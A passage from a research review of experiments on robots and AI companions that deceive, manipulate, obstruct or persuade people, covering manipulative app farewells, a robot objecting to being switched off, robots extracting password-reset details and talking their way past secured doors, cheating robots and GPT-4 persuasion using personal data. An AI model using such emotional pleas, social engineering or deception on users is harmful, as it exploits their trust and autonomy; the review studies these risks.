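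These results are mildly reassuring about a robot that teaches history in a cheerful voice. They are less relevant to the companion robot, because van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept the deception weak and Pepper never used its apparent feelings to ask for anything. Thirteen of the participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, whereas a company selling companionship would probably find its most attached customers among lonely people. Even in this group, two in 14 became highly attached within four sessions, and a firm could earn a lot from a minority of that size.

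### What the robots knew about the participants

| Study | What the robot could use about the individual | Who wrote its appeal | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | The last move in the game | The researchers; an operator ran the robot | A delay, and visible unease in some |
| Horstmann and colleagues | The answers just given | The researchers; an operator picked replies from a script | Slightly more stress in people who liked the robot |
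| Briggs and Scheutz | The order just given | The researchers | Discomfort about giving the order |
| Wieringa | Nothing personal | The researchers, as recorded sounds and eye movements | Guilt, or a boring task |
| Saunderson and Nejat | Nothing personal; chance decided the strategy | The researchers | At worst, a poorer guess |
| van Maris and colleagues | Replies to simple questions | The researchers; an operator advanced the script | Nobody became upset in the sessions; two became highly attached |

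None of these robots had a lasting model of the person, and none gained anything when an appeal succeeded. The harm was slight, and in several of the studies the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The experiments show that making the same plea to everyone is enough to change some people's behaviour, so a robot can manipulate people emotionally without knowing anything about them individually.

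In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it objected. The objection slowed down only people with milder views. A robot that could tell the two groups apart might plead only with the second, but the robot in this experiment did not use people's attitudes, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire.

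### Toys and companion apps

Commercial products differ from these experiments in that their makers can profit when users stay. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested toys that use AI to talk with children and published the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Some of the toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. A language model can produce such a line while playing a friend, even if the company didn't write it. The tests don't show that this behavior makes children play for longer.

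Children may be easier to influence than the testers were. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which children treated robots as social beings and even friends, and told them secrets they would not have told an adult. A toy that stored those secrets would have far more information about its owner than any robot in the table above.

The most detailed measurements come from companion apps, which have no body. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps and is the source of the emotional blackmail that Babel and colleagues describe. The apps answered more than a third of the farewells with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user was about to miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back.

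The researchers then tested such messages in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not, so some people who stayed were probably arguing with the app.

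The same messages also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measures success by the length of each conversation would notice the longer conversations but could easily miss these reactions. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that the subscription robot's pleas would make its owner spend longer with it in the evenings, but it also suggests that they could eventually lead her to cancel her subscription.

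People who are already attached to a chatbot may find it harder to leave. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations. According to Berzuk and colleagues, users reacted so strongly that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" with the chatbot had begun before the change. These users were distressed by losing part of the product rather than by anything the chatbot said to keep them, so a companion can harm an attached user without manipulating her.

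An app that manipulates farewells mainly has to recognise that the user is leaving, and she usually tells it so. A home robot could notice earlier, when she picks up her coat. It could also follow her to the door, but the experiments with apps do not measure how much its presence there would add to the effect.

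## Experiments in which people follow a misleading robot

The aggressive shell-game robot could win by pointing to the wrong button because its partner always went where it pointed. But a person can ignore where a robot points, especially if the robot has already been wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do so in settings from a staged fire to the offer of a free cookie.

### A guide robot in a staged fire

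The best-known test is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

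The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which had exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly beforehand. Robinette had expected the bad guidance to make people less likely to follow the robot. The bad guidance may still have had some effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow an unreliable robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 people in that half would follow it.

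Another 16 people took part in variants of the experiment. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In the most extreme variant, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Gizmodo describes what the six people in that variant did, and R&D World (2016) gives totals for all 42 volunteers. The middle row of this table is those totals minus the other results.

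| Version | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad guidance beforehand, then a rear exit | 26 | All followed the robot |
| Other malfunctions | 10 | 9 followed, 1 left by the marked exit |
| Robot points to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 went in, 2 waited with the robot, 2 left by the marked exit |

People had some reason to follow the robot to the rear exit. The exit was real, and, as Gizmodo points out, they may have assumed the robot was programmed to find the best way out, for instance if the fire was near the main door. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because people could see something was wrong. Two of the six squeezed past a couch to get in anyway, but all six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

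*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) confirms that people will follow a robot away from a familiar exit. After an unannounced smoke alarm, a robot offered to lead people to a more distant and less familiar exit, and about 95% accepted. The study had 112 participants, some alone and some in groups. It is a weaker test of overtrust than the dark room experiment because the less familiar exit was still a valid way out.

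Other people's behaviour can weaken a robot's influence. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulated emergency could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) also tested a robot against a simulated crowd in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. A false explanation could presumably make people more likely to follow a misleading robot.

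Results with physical robots also vary widely. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions an experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, knew of no other evacuation experiment outside his own group that had tested a physical robot on people.

### A treasure hunt that ended in a gamble

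In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a robot use social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or doing something that may harm them. The researchers followed a model by Kevin Mitnick, a former hacker, in which an attacker gathers information about the target, builds trust and then exploits it. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives a full account.

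Sixty-one people in Italy each spent time alone in a room with iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. The robot began with a few minutes of small talk, asking for their date and place of birth, their boss's name, the names of their siblings and pets, and their Facebook username. The researchers based most of the questions on those that banks and websites use to reset passwords. An experimenter controlled when the robot spoke, but its lines were scripted.

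About 92% of participants answered every question, and three people declined a few. Participants rated the questions as not very intrusive (2.4 out of 7 on average). Five said they felt freer to answer because a machine could not have hidden motives or prejudge them. The participants had also signed a consent form in a research institute, which probably made them feel safe. Most said they would have given a person the same answers, but no human interviewer asked the questions, so the experiment can't show whether the robot obtained more information than a friendly stranger would have.

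For the next part, the robot ran without an operator. Participants had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and could touch the robot's chest for a hint. Its hints were always correct. For each egg, people looked where the robot pointed at least 93% of the time. They also came to depend on it more. Among those who never found all five eggs, only 30% went straight back for another hint after failing to find the first egg where the robot had pointed, but by the fifth egg, everyone still playing did.

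The robot then offered the 37 people who had found all five eggs a gamble. If they found a sixth egg in the time they had left plus three minutes, they would win €15, but otherwise they would lose everything. It added that it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, including people who had scored as highly averse to risk, and 16 found the egg. At that success rate, the gamble was worth 16/37 × €15, or about €6.49, which is a euro less than the prize they already had. (The researchers paid everyone €15 in the end.)

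It is unclear how much the robot's recommendation contributed, because no comparison group received the offer without it. Twenty-three people said that it had influenced them and nine said that it had not. On average, people touched the robot's chest to accept about a second before it finished speaking. They may have read ahead, since its words also appeared on a screen, but some had perhaps already decided. Several were enjoying the game and were pleased to continue, and they risked losing only €7.50.

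Participants who gambled and lost liked iCub more after the game than before it, and trusted its abilities more. Aroyo suggests that they empathized with it as if it were a child who might feel bad about their loss; on average, participants guessed its age at about 11. A robot that gave bad advice on purpose would benefit from this reaction, but iCub had helped participants honestly throughout the game, so they had little reason to blame it.

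*The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch et al., 2021) included the comparison that the treasure hunt lacked. In the experiment, 180 students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned money, but a student lost the money for a balloon if it burst. Some students played alone, some with a silent robot and some with a robot that encouraged them to keep pumping. The encouraged students took more risks than the others, while the silent robot made no significant difference. This suggests the robot's words mattered more than its presence. The encouraged students also earned more, so the experiment is evidence that a robot can increase risk-taking, but not that it can persuade people to make bad bets.

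### A robot at a secured door

Researchers at Ghent University also tested social engineering outside the laboratory. They worked with Kaspersky, which sells security products and so benefits when people worry about hacked robots. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues' *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (2020) describes three small studies whose participant numbers add up to about 41, though Kaspersky puts the total at around 50. In all three, a hidden operator played the part of an attacker who had taken over a Pepper robot, controlling it and speaking through it in a disguised voice.

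The first study took place in a Ghent building with a public library on its lower floors and a research institute and other offices above. Staff needed a badge to enter the secured area and had strict instructions to let nobody else in. Pepper waited by the entrance and asked passers-by to hold the door. Of 20 people, eight let it in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused.

The researchers then disguised Pepper as a pizza courier and put it at the entrance around lunchtime. This time staff let it in on all of its roughly dozen attempts. The pizza gave the robot an obvious reason to be there and left it without a free hand to open the door. The time of day had also changed, so it is unclear which of these differences led staff to let it in. The researchers also didn't send a human courier, whom staff might have let in just as readily. The result is still useful evidence because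 the staff were doing their normal work and broke a real rule by letting the robot in.

In the second study, five people believed they were evaluating Pepper's conversation skills. The operator obtained about one piece of personal information per minute, often without asking for it directly. In one conversation, the robot asked how the participant had got there, joked that it couldn't cycle because it had no legs, and moved on to cars. The participant mentioned getting a first car as an eighteenth-birthday present and gave the year, which revealed the participant's age. According to Verdict, this approach failed with only one of the five.

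The third study asked four people to follow the robot's instructions as if they were training to be office cleaners. All four plugged an unknown USB stick into a laptop, which could have infected it with malware, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot what was inside. Wolfert and colleagues warn that people may have obeyed because they thought the robot was speaking for the experimenter. The robot's skill in conversation also came from its operator.

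### A persuasive robot run by a language model

A language model can now handle much of a robot's conversation. In *Exploring Persuasive Interactions with Generative Social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected a Pepper robot to a version of GPT-4, which composed the robot's arguments and chose its gestures. Twelve participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, the robot tried to change their minds, and they could question it before deciding again.

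The researchers had instructed the robot to argue for whichever option the participant had given the least, and not to compromise. Two people with opposite preferences would therefore have heard opposite advice, with reasons to support it. The arguments might all have been true, but the robot's recommendation was no evidence about which option was best, because it chose a side using only the decision the participant had just made.

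Participants responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, though how persuasive they found the robot depended heavily on context. They wanted more personal arguments and a clearer idea of the robot's role. The pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, with 12 participants divided by whether Pepper wore a jacket and glasses and whether the model had information about this outfit. It mainly showed that researchers can run this type of experiment without a hidden operator, despite speech recognition errors and pauses of about three seconds.

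### Turning down a robot's money

People can also be suspicious of harmless robots. In *Too Good to Be True*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a person or a robot offer people a cookie, either alone or with two dollars. Some participants met the person or robot, while others saw a picture online. People were less likely to accept the offer when it included money, whether it came from a person or a robot.

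The researchers explain this by *phantom costs*, hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer is unexpectedly generous. People normally expect others to act in self-interest. If somebody pays them to eat a cookie without saying why, they look for a reason and might wonder whether the cookie is poisoned. An earlier study by Vonasch and others found the same effect between people. When participants met the person making the offer, 39.4% accepted the cookie alone but only 20.5% accepted it with two dollars.

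This does not mean that people are generally more suspicious of robots. Participants accepted the robot's offers more often than the human's. They were more likely to accept the human's offers if they met the human in person than if they saw a picture, but meeting the robot in person made no difference.

Some of iCub's participants answered its questions more freely because they believed a machine could have no hidden motives, but the researchers had designed the questions to collect the kind of information that attackers use. People in the cookie experiment apparently imagined hidden motives when a robot offered them money, although the cookie had no hidden drawback.

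### Why people comply in some cases and refuse in others

These experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but some of the differences could plausibly explain their results. One is whether the robot has made mistakes before. People in the staged fire followed a robot that had guided them badly, whereas Georgia Tech's earlier research in simulations had found the opposite. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), participants found their way through a virtual maze and chose in each round whether to use a robot guide. A technical report on this line of work by Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a single failure.

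The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot in the fire became an authority figure, whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Wagner's review also argues that people in an emergency are tense and easily influenced, and react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. But people in the maze experiments were short of time too, so time pressure alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People in the building faced real smoke, and the robot's earlier mistake had only led them on a short detour, whereas the robot in the maze failed at the same task people would need it for again.

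The variants of the fire experiment support this second explanation. People mostly overlooked earlier malfunctions but hesitated when the robot made an obvious mistake during the evacuation. So an error may matter more if it bears directly on the decision someone has to make. The evidence is unsettled, however. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with their framework for explaining trust in terms of risk.

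The stakes also matter, both in following the robot and in refusing. *Faulty Robot HRI Study*, a student replication, summarises an earlier experiment in which people said they trusted a faulty robot less but followed its instructions about as often as those of a robot that worked properly. They were less willing to cooperate when the task was irrevocable or possibly harmful. In a fire, though, refusing to follow the robot may be as dangerous as following it. Someone who turns down a cookie loses almost nothing, so even a vague suspicion is enough reason to refuse.

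People seem to comply more when a robot has a recognisable role. The pizza may have given Pepper such a role, as the sign on the evacuation robot's side may have done for that robot. In another experiment in Aroyo's thesis, an android that looked like a famous person made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants recognised this and hesitated, but eventually obeyed.

A robot can have less authority than a person, however. IT World Canada's *3 ways robots will try to manipulate you* reports an experiment by researchers in Manitoba and British Columbia in which either a Nao robot or a human told people to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious task. With the robot, 46% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% with the human. Some told the robot it must be broken but carried on.

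A robot's role may make people more likely to comply partly because it explains the request. A courier has to get into the building to deliver a pizza, and a guide robot is supposed to point to exits, but a robot that pays someone to eat a cookie has no obvious purpose. This would also explain why people were more willing to leave the crowd for a robot that gave reasons. This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments independently varied the robot's role, its past errors, the stakes and the time pressure.

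If that is right, the subscription robot doesn't need an emergency to keep its owner at home. It is already familiar to her as a companion, it gives a reason for wanting her to stay, and postponing one visit seems easy to undo. She would have more reason to be suspicious if it offered her money.

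## Experiments in which robots block, cheat or compete with people

The misleading robots in the last section succeeded only when people followed them. A robot needs less cooperation to obstruct someone. It can block her path, take something before she can, slow down her decision or discourage her from trying. Researchers have studied all of these, though several of the experiments were mainly about something else.

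### Corridors and doorways

A robot can block people reliably without knowing anything about them as individuals. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants walked towards an oncoming robot in a corridor 17.5 m long and 1.85 m wide. People in North America usually keep to the right when passing each other, but the robot always moved to its left, which put it in front of anyone who followed the custom. It began its turn only 2.75 m away, which left people too little room to avoid it, and it stopped if it came within a metre of them.

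The researchers designed this conflict to test whether people understood the robot's turn signal, because only someone who reacted to the signal would get out of the way in time. The participants did not understand it. In preliminary tests for a later version of the experiment, *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), the robot and the pedestrians came into conflict every time. In the study itself, the robot signalled from 4 m away with either a light or the gaze of an animated head, and people found the gaze easier to interpret.

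The robot's success depended on a custom that most people in the region share. A robot meant to delay people could use the same custom, and the blocking would look accidental, because two people in a corridor often block each other by stepping the same way.

In *After You*, Thomas and Vaughan (2018) had a small robot negotiate with people over who would go through a doorway first, using movement but no speech. People respected the robot's right of way in only about half of the encounters, according to a summary in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021). The participants looked for the quickest way to end the deadlock, and some would have preferred the robot to ask. Vaughan and Thomas (2019) used this feedback to design a more communicative and assertive robot in *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social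 Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*.

People also have to recognise when a robot is giving way. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed 102 people videos of a robot yielding at a doorway in different ways, and the viewers found backing off the most acceptable signal. A robot that stops in the doorway without signalling that it is yielding may delay someone even if its software has already given her priority.

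### Asking someone to move

Babel and colleagues ran two online studies in which a cleaning robot needed the space a person was using. In one, 61 people, mostly students, imagined blocking the robot's way while putting luggage into a locker at a railway station. In the other, 93 people imagined that they were getting a kitchen ready for a party in 15 minutes when a robot came in to vacuum. Participants in both studies watched short videos of the robots, read what each robot would do or say, and chose whether to move, finish their own task first or stay where they were.

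The researchers compared 15 approaches in each setting. The table shows four of them, with the share of people who said they would move before finishing their task.

| Setting and approach | Would move | Acceptance (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Station: promises to thank the person so that bystanders notice | 86% | 5.1 |
| Station: gets louder so that bystanders notice the person in the way | 41% | 2.6 |
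| Kitchen: asks the person to step aside, then to leave the room | 46% | 4.5 |
| Kitchen: thanks the person for leaving before they have agreed | 26% | 3.7 |

At the station, apologising or saying thank you worked as well as the promise of public thanks. Threatening to call security, repeating "Get out of the way!" and other unfriendly approaches worked about as badly as getting louder. Babel and colleagues had expected unfriendly robots to be less acceptable but more effective, and were wrong about the effectiveness. In the kitchen, about a third of people refused to move when the robot ordered them out or threatened to go on strike. Nine people wrote that they would switch the robot off if it was unfriendly.

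An appeal to pity also failed at the station. The robot called itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", and people rated this negatively and trusted it less than most of the friendly approaches. In the kitchen, people rated a similar line positively but found emotional appeals acceptable only from a member of the household. Under the later framework by Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, cleaning robots need no humanlike features, which makes a plea for pity hard to justify.

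The findings on humour are inconsistent. At the station, the robot tried humour by promising good weather the next day if the person moved. Babel and colleagues list this among the approaches that were neither effective nor accepted there, but later recommend humour for public places.

A robot that seemed powerful got more compliance at the station and less at home. The researchers suggest that passers-by see the robot as a representative of the cleaning company, whereas owners expect to be in charge of their own machines. If so, the subscription robot would be more likely to persuade its owner to stay in by asking nicely than by ordering her to.

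These figures are based on what people said they would do. About 20 people rated each approach at the station and 32 in the kitchen. Someone who is actually in a hurry may ignore even a polite robot. Personality, attitudes to robots and previous experience with them did not predict who would comply, although the samples may have been too small to show an effect.

In *Out of my way!*, Jenkin, Friedman and Goedicke compared ways for a robot to ask people to move. The robot seemed more dominant when it combined several kinds of signal, but the researchers struggled to measure how well it cleared a path because some people were testing or playing with it.

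Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it. The robot's explanations did not significantly affect their trust.

### Losing a prize to a robot

The competitive shell-game robot played only against another robot. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues studied how people react when a robot denies them a prize. Forty students each played a game with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which misjudged their performance and so kept them from winning $20.

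In interviews afterwards, 65% of participants held the robot morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than a vending machine. Robovie had no use for the money and did not keep it, so participants lost money because of the robot but were not competing with it. The result still suggests that many people blame a robot for a loss even when its behaviour looks like an error.

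### Slowing a decision with a look

A robot can also delay people without physically blocking them. In *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity and delays decision-making processes*, Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021) had people play a version of the game of chicken against iCub, the childlike robot from the treasure hunt. Two players drive towards each other, and each decides whether to swerve. A player who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. Each player therefore has to guess what the other will do.

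Before each decision, iCub either looked the player in the eye or looked away. People took longer to decide when it looked at them. The researchers analysed the delay with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until the total reaches a threshold and then decides. The delay corresponded to a higher threshold, meaning people needed more evidence before deciding. Their brain activity also differed depending on where iCub looked.

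The slower decisions were not necessarily worse, since the eye contact may simply have given people more to think about. Players who mostly saw iCub look away were more likely to adopt a strategy centred on their own outcomes, so gaze may affect which choice people make as well as how quickly. The experiment measured reaction times in a computer game. A companion robot that stared at its owner while she was deciding whether to go out might make her hesitate, but the experiment gives no reason to think the delay would be long enough to matter.

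### Discouraging a player

Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2019) tested whether a robot's remarks could make people play worse. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game*, 40 people played 35 rounds of a game about guarding and stealing treasure against a Pepper robot. Such games have a mathematically best response to each situation, so the researchers could measure how rationally people played. The robot encouraged some players and belittled others, for instance by telling them they were terrible players.

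Both groups improved with practice, but the players whom the robot criticised played less rationally than those it encouraged, and thought worse of the robot. Because the experiment compared criticism with encouragement, some of the difference may have come from encouragement helping people rather than criticism harming them.

Knowing that the remarks came from a program did not seem to protect people from their effect. One participant disliked what the robot said but did not blame it, because somebody had programmed it that way. Technically sophisticated players also did worse. This resembles what Sætra calls partial deception.

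The robot generated its comments without a hidden operator. General insults were enough, so it did not have to find out what each player was sensitive about. A robot that knew its user had always felt they were bad at mathematics could choose a more hurtful remark, but this experiment did not test whether such remarks would work better.

### Cheating at rock-paper-scissors

People can recognise when a robot breaks the rules of a game because both players know the rules. In *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*, Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. Nico played fairly throughout with one group. With a second group, it claimed to have won several rounds that it had lost. With a third, it changed its gesture to the winning one after seeing the player's hand.

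Players were more socially engaged with the cheating robots and more likely to describe them as having mental states. They were more likely to call it cheating when Nico changed its gesture than when it announced the wrong winner, which they often took for a malfunction, as though the robot had misread a hand or mixed up the rules.

Both cheats give Nico the same undeserved win, but a faulty camera could easily explain a wrong announcement. Changing from paper to rock after seeing scissors makes sense only if the robot has recognised the scissors, knows what beats them and is trying to win. This is probably why the robot seemed more like an agent with intentions when it changed its gesture.

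There was another possible explanation, because the robot that changed its gesture also moved more than the others. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. They had a robot change its gesture in front of 83 people, but varied what the change achieved:

| The robot's change of gesture | Effect on the player |
|---|---|
| From losing to winning | A win becomes a loss |
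| From losing to a tie | A win becomes a tie |
| From winning to a tie | A loss becomes a tie |
| From winning to losing | A loss becomes a win |

The robot broke the same rule with the same kind of movement in all four versions, so the extra movement can't explain why people reacted more strongly to one of them. When the change turned the robot's loss into a win, people were more likely to report it and far more likely to protest aloud. They also rated the robot as less fair and less honest.

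Litoiu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for a "cheating detector", an idea from evolutionary psychology that people are especially alert to others who break a rule to benefit themselves at someone else's expense. Annoyance at losing might explain part of the result, but people noticed less often when the robot changed its loss into a tie, which also took a win away from the player. The full reversal seems to have mattered, either because it left the player worse off or because it made the robot's motive more obvious.

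How a robot cheats affects how likely people are to detect it. People readily see a goal behind a visible change that makes the robot win, but they may attribute a false statement with the same result to a malfunction. In these experiments, though, programmers chose when and how the robots cheated.

### Which deceptions people are willing to justify

People who know that a robot has deceived someone condemn some deceptions more than others. Readers of the three stories by Rosero and colleagues approved, on average, of the care robot's lie about a dead husband, but not of the cleaning robot's secret filming or the shop robot's complaints. The researchers also asked readers to justify what each robot had done.

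| Story | Called the robot deceptive | Gave one of the common justifications | Said it was not justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 93 of 169 | 98 | 10 |
| Secret filming | 117 of 161 | 38 | 58 |
| Complaints of soreness | 92 of 166 | 45 | 38 |

To justify the lie, 64 people said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared the woman's feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned robberies or safety, since the story said there had been burglaries in the area, and 15 thought the owner might be checking how well the robot cleaned. Nearly all the common justifications for the shop robot's complaints were that it was trying to bond with its colleagues. But because it complained, one of them told it to stop working and got another person to carry the couch, so readers may have disapproved partly because somebody else had to do the robot's job.

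Thirty-eight people were unsure about the shop robot, the same number as for the lie, and 32 were unsure about the filming. Rosero and colleagues had expected more uncertainty about the shop robot, because philosophers disagree about whether a show of feeling is deceptive.

Rosero and colleagues compare the filming story to a real case that MIT Technology Review reported in 2022. During tests of new software, Roomba robot vacuums had taken pictures in people's homes, including pictures of young children and of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the images had agreed to the recording. The researchers argue that burying such permission in a long user agreement can still deceive people.

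The stakes also affect people's judgements. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked 100 members of the public about two kinds of well-meant deception. In one, a robot deceives a frustrated older adult to keep them engaged in learning to sort their pills. In the other, a robot lets a frustrated child win at Connect Four by playing badly or allowing the child to break the rules.

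When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, people were significantly less willing to accept deception about the pills than about the games. After a single mistake by each, the difference was not quite significant. The researchers also asked 22 ethics experts to apply five moral theories to the same cases. When the mistakes were serious, the experts objected significantly more to deception about the pills under every theory except Rawls's theory of justice.

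### Apologies and repeated deception

A robot that has lied can try to win back a person's trust. In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) had people rush a friend to hospital in a driving simulation. A robotic assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay within the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of five responses. It apologised for deceiving them, apologised more emotionally, explained that it had feared they would drive recklessly, said only that it was sorry, or did not mention the lie.

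Rogers and colleagues tested 341 people online and 20 in person. None of the robot's responses fully restored trust. A plain "I am sorry" worked best, although it was the only apology that did not admit to deception. The researchers suggest that people assume false information from a robot is a mistake unless the robot tells them otherwise. Among people who knew that the robot had lied on purpose, the explanation worked best.

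Many players also took Nico's false announcements for a fault. Esposito and colleagues could restrict their systematic review to deliberate deception because researchers know how their robots work. A person dealing with a robot has to guess whether it misled her deliberately, and if she assumes it made a mistake, she will excuse a deceptive robot the first time she catches it.

The excuse that the robot made a mistake becomes less convincing with repetition, provided that the user keeps track of who benefits. If an honest but faulty robot's mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt her, the chance that five in a row would all hurt her is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and for ten it is about 0.1%. A deceptive robot could disguise the pattern by also making mistakes in her favour, though this would set back its own objective. Litoiu's results suggest that she would pay less attention to those mistakes,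 so the robot might need to make more of them than simple counting would imply.

The subscription robot's owner can notice a pattern only if she finds out that the robot's statements were false. The drivers discovered the lie because they were told about it during the experiment. If the owner stays in because the robot says the buses are running late, she may never check the timetable. A robot that misleads without saying anything false, like Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot, would be harder still to catch.

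## How much knowledge of the individual adds

Most of the robots in these experiments treated everyone alike and still influenced some people. The same robots might have had more influence if they had known the person, but very few experiments with robots have tested this.

A good test would compare three versions of one robot, all with the same goal and the same instructions. One would have an accurate model of the participant, one a wrong model (for instance, another participant's) and one no model. Researchers often leave out the wrong model. Without it, they can't tell whether the robot succeeded because it knew the person or because having any profile at all made it talk differently. This table gives invented rates of compliance for three possible results:

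| What the result would mean | Accurate model | Wrong model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the person helps | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Seeming to know the person helps | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Mistakes about the person hurt | 40% | 25% | 40% |

An experiment that compares only an accurate model of the person with no model would show 55% against 40% whether real knowledge helps or only the appearance of it does. An experiment that compares only accurate and wrong models would show a 15-point gap if knowledge helps, but also if knowledge adds nothing and mistakes put people off.

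### Robots that adapt to people

The best-known field experiment has the second of these gaps. In *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019) describe Sam, a robot that asked passers-by for help. Sam learned a little about each person's cultural background and changed its story and text to match. People helped for significantly longer when it did. But according to Sanoubari's thesis on the experiment, *A Machiavellian robot in the wild* (2018), the comparison was with a robot that mismatched the person's culture. The difference may therefore come from the match encouraging people to help or from the mismatch discouraging them.

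Sam also knew very little about each person as an individual, since millions of people share a culture. Even so, the result made Sanoubari and colleagues uneasy. They first saw it as a success, then noticed that their robot had used what it knew about people to get more free work out of them, with little benefit to those people. They asked other researchers whether this was good design or manipulation.

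Research on matching a robot to its user's personality has mostly measured outcomes other than influence. Vonschallen and colleagues, who ran the pilot with Pepper and the charities, cite work by Banna and colleagues in which a robot adapted what it said to the user's personality and added gestures that suited the context. People were significantly more satisfied with the conversation, but this doesn't show that they would be more likely to comply with the robot, and the gestures may have contributed to their satisfaction.

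In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) varied the information given to a robot's language model, but used no robot or real patient. They had ChatGPT write the lines of a robot that tries to get an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The patient gave the same replies every time, first about not being in the mood and finally about possibly having the flu. In some versions, ChatGPT was told that the patient was 85 and had worked as an administrative assistant. The 27 people who rated a selection of the dialogues found it significantly more persuasive when it had this information.

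The analysis linked this gain to the model seeming more assertive and expressive. An office career has little to do with physiotherapy, so the facts may have changed the model's manner more than its arguments. If so, a false age and profession might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test false information.

### Larger experiments with AI that has no body

The larger experiments used language models that communicated only in writing. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, including gender, age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher than when they debated a human. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage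 over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises the version published in 2025, which has 900 participants and almost the same result. GPT-4 with personal data succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such data. (Odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 1.81 to 1, so the two figures appear to express the same finding.)

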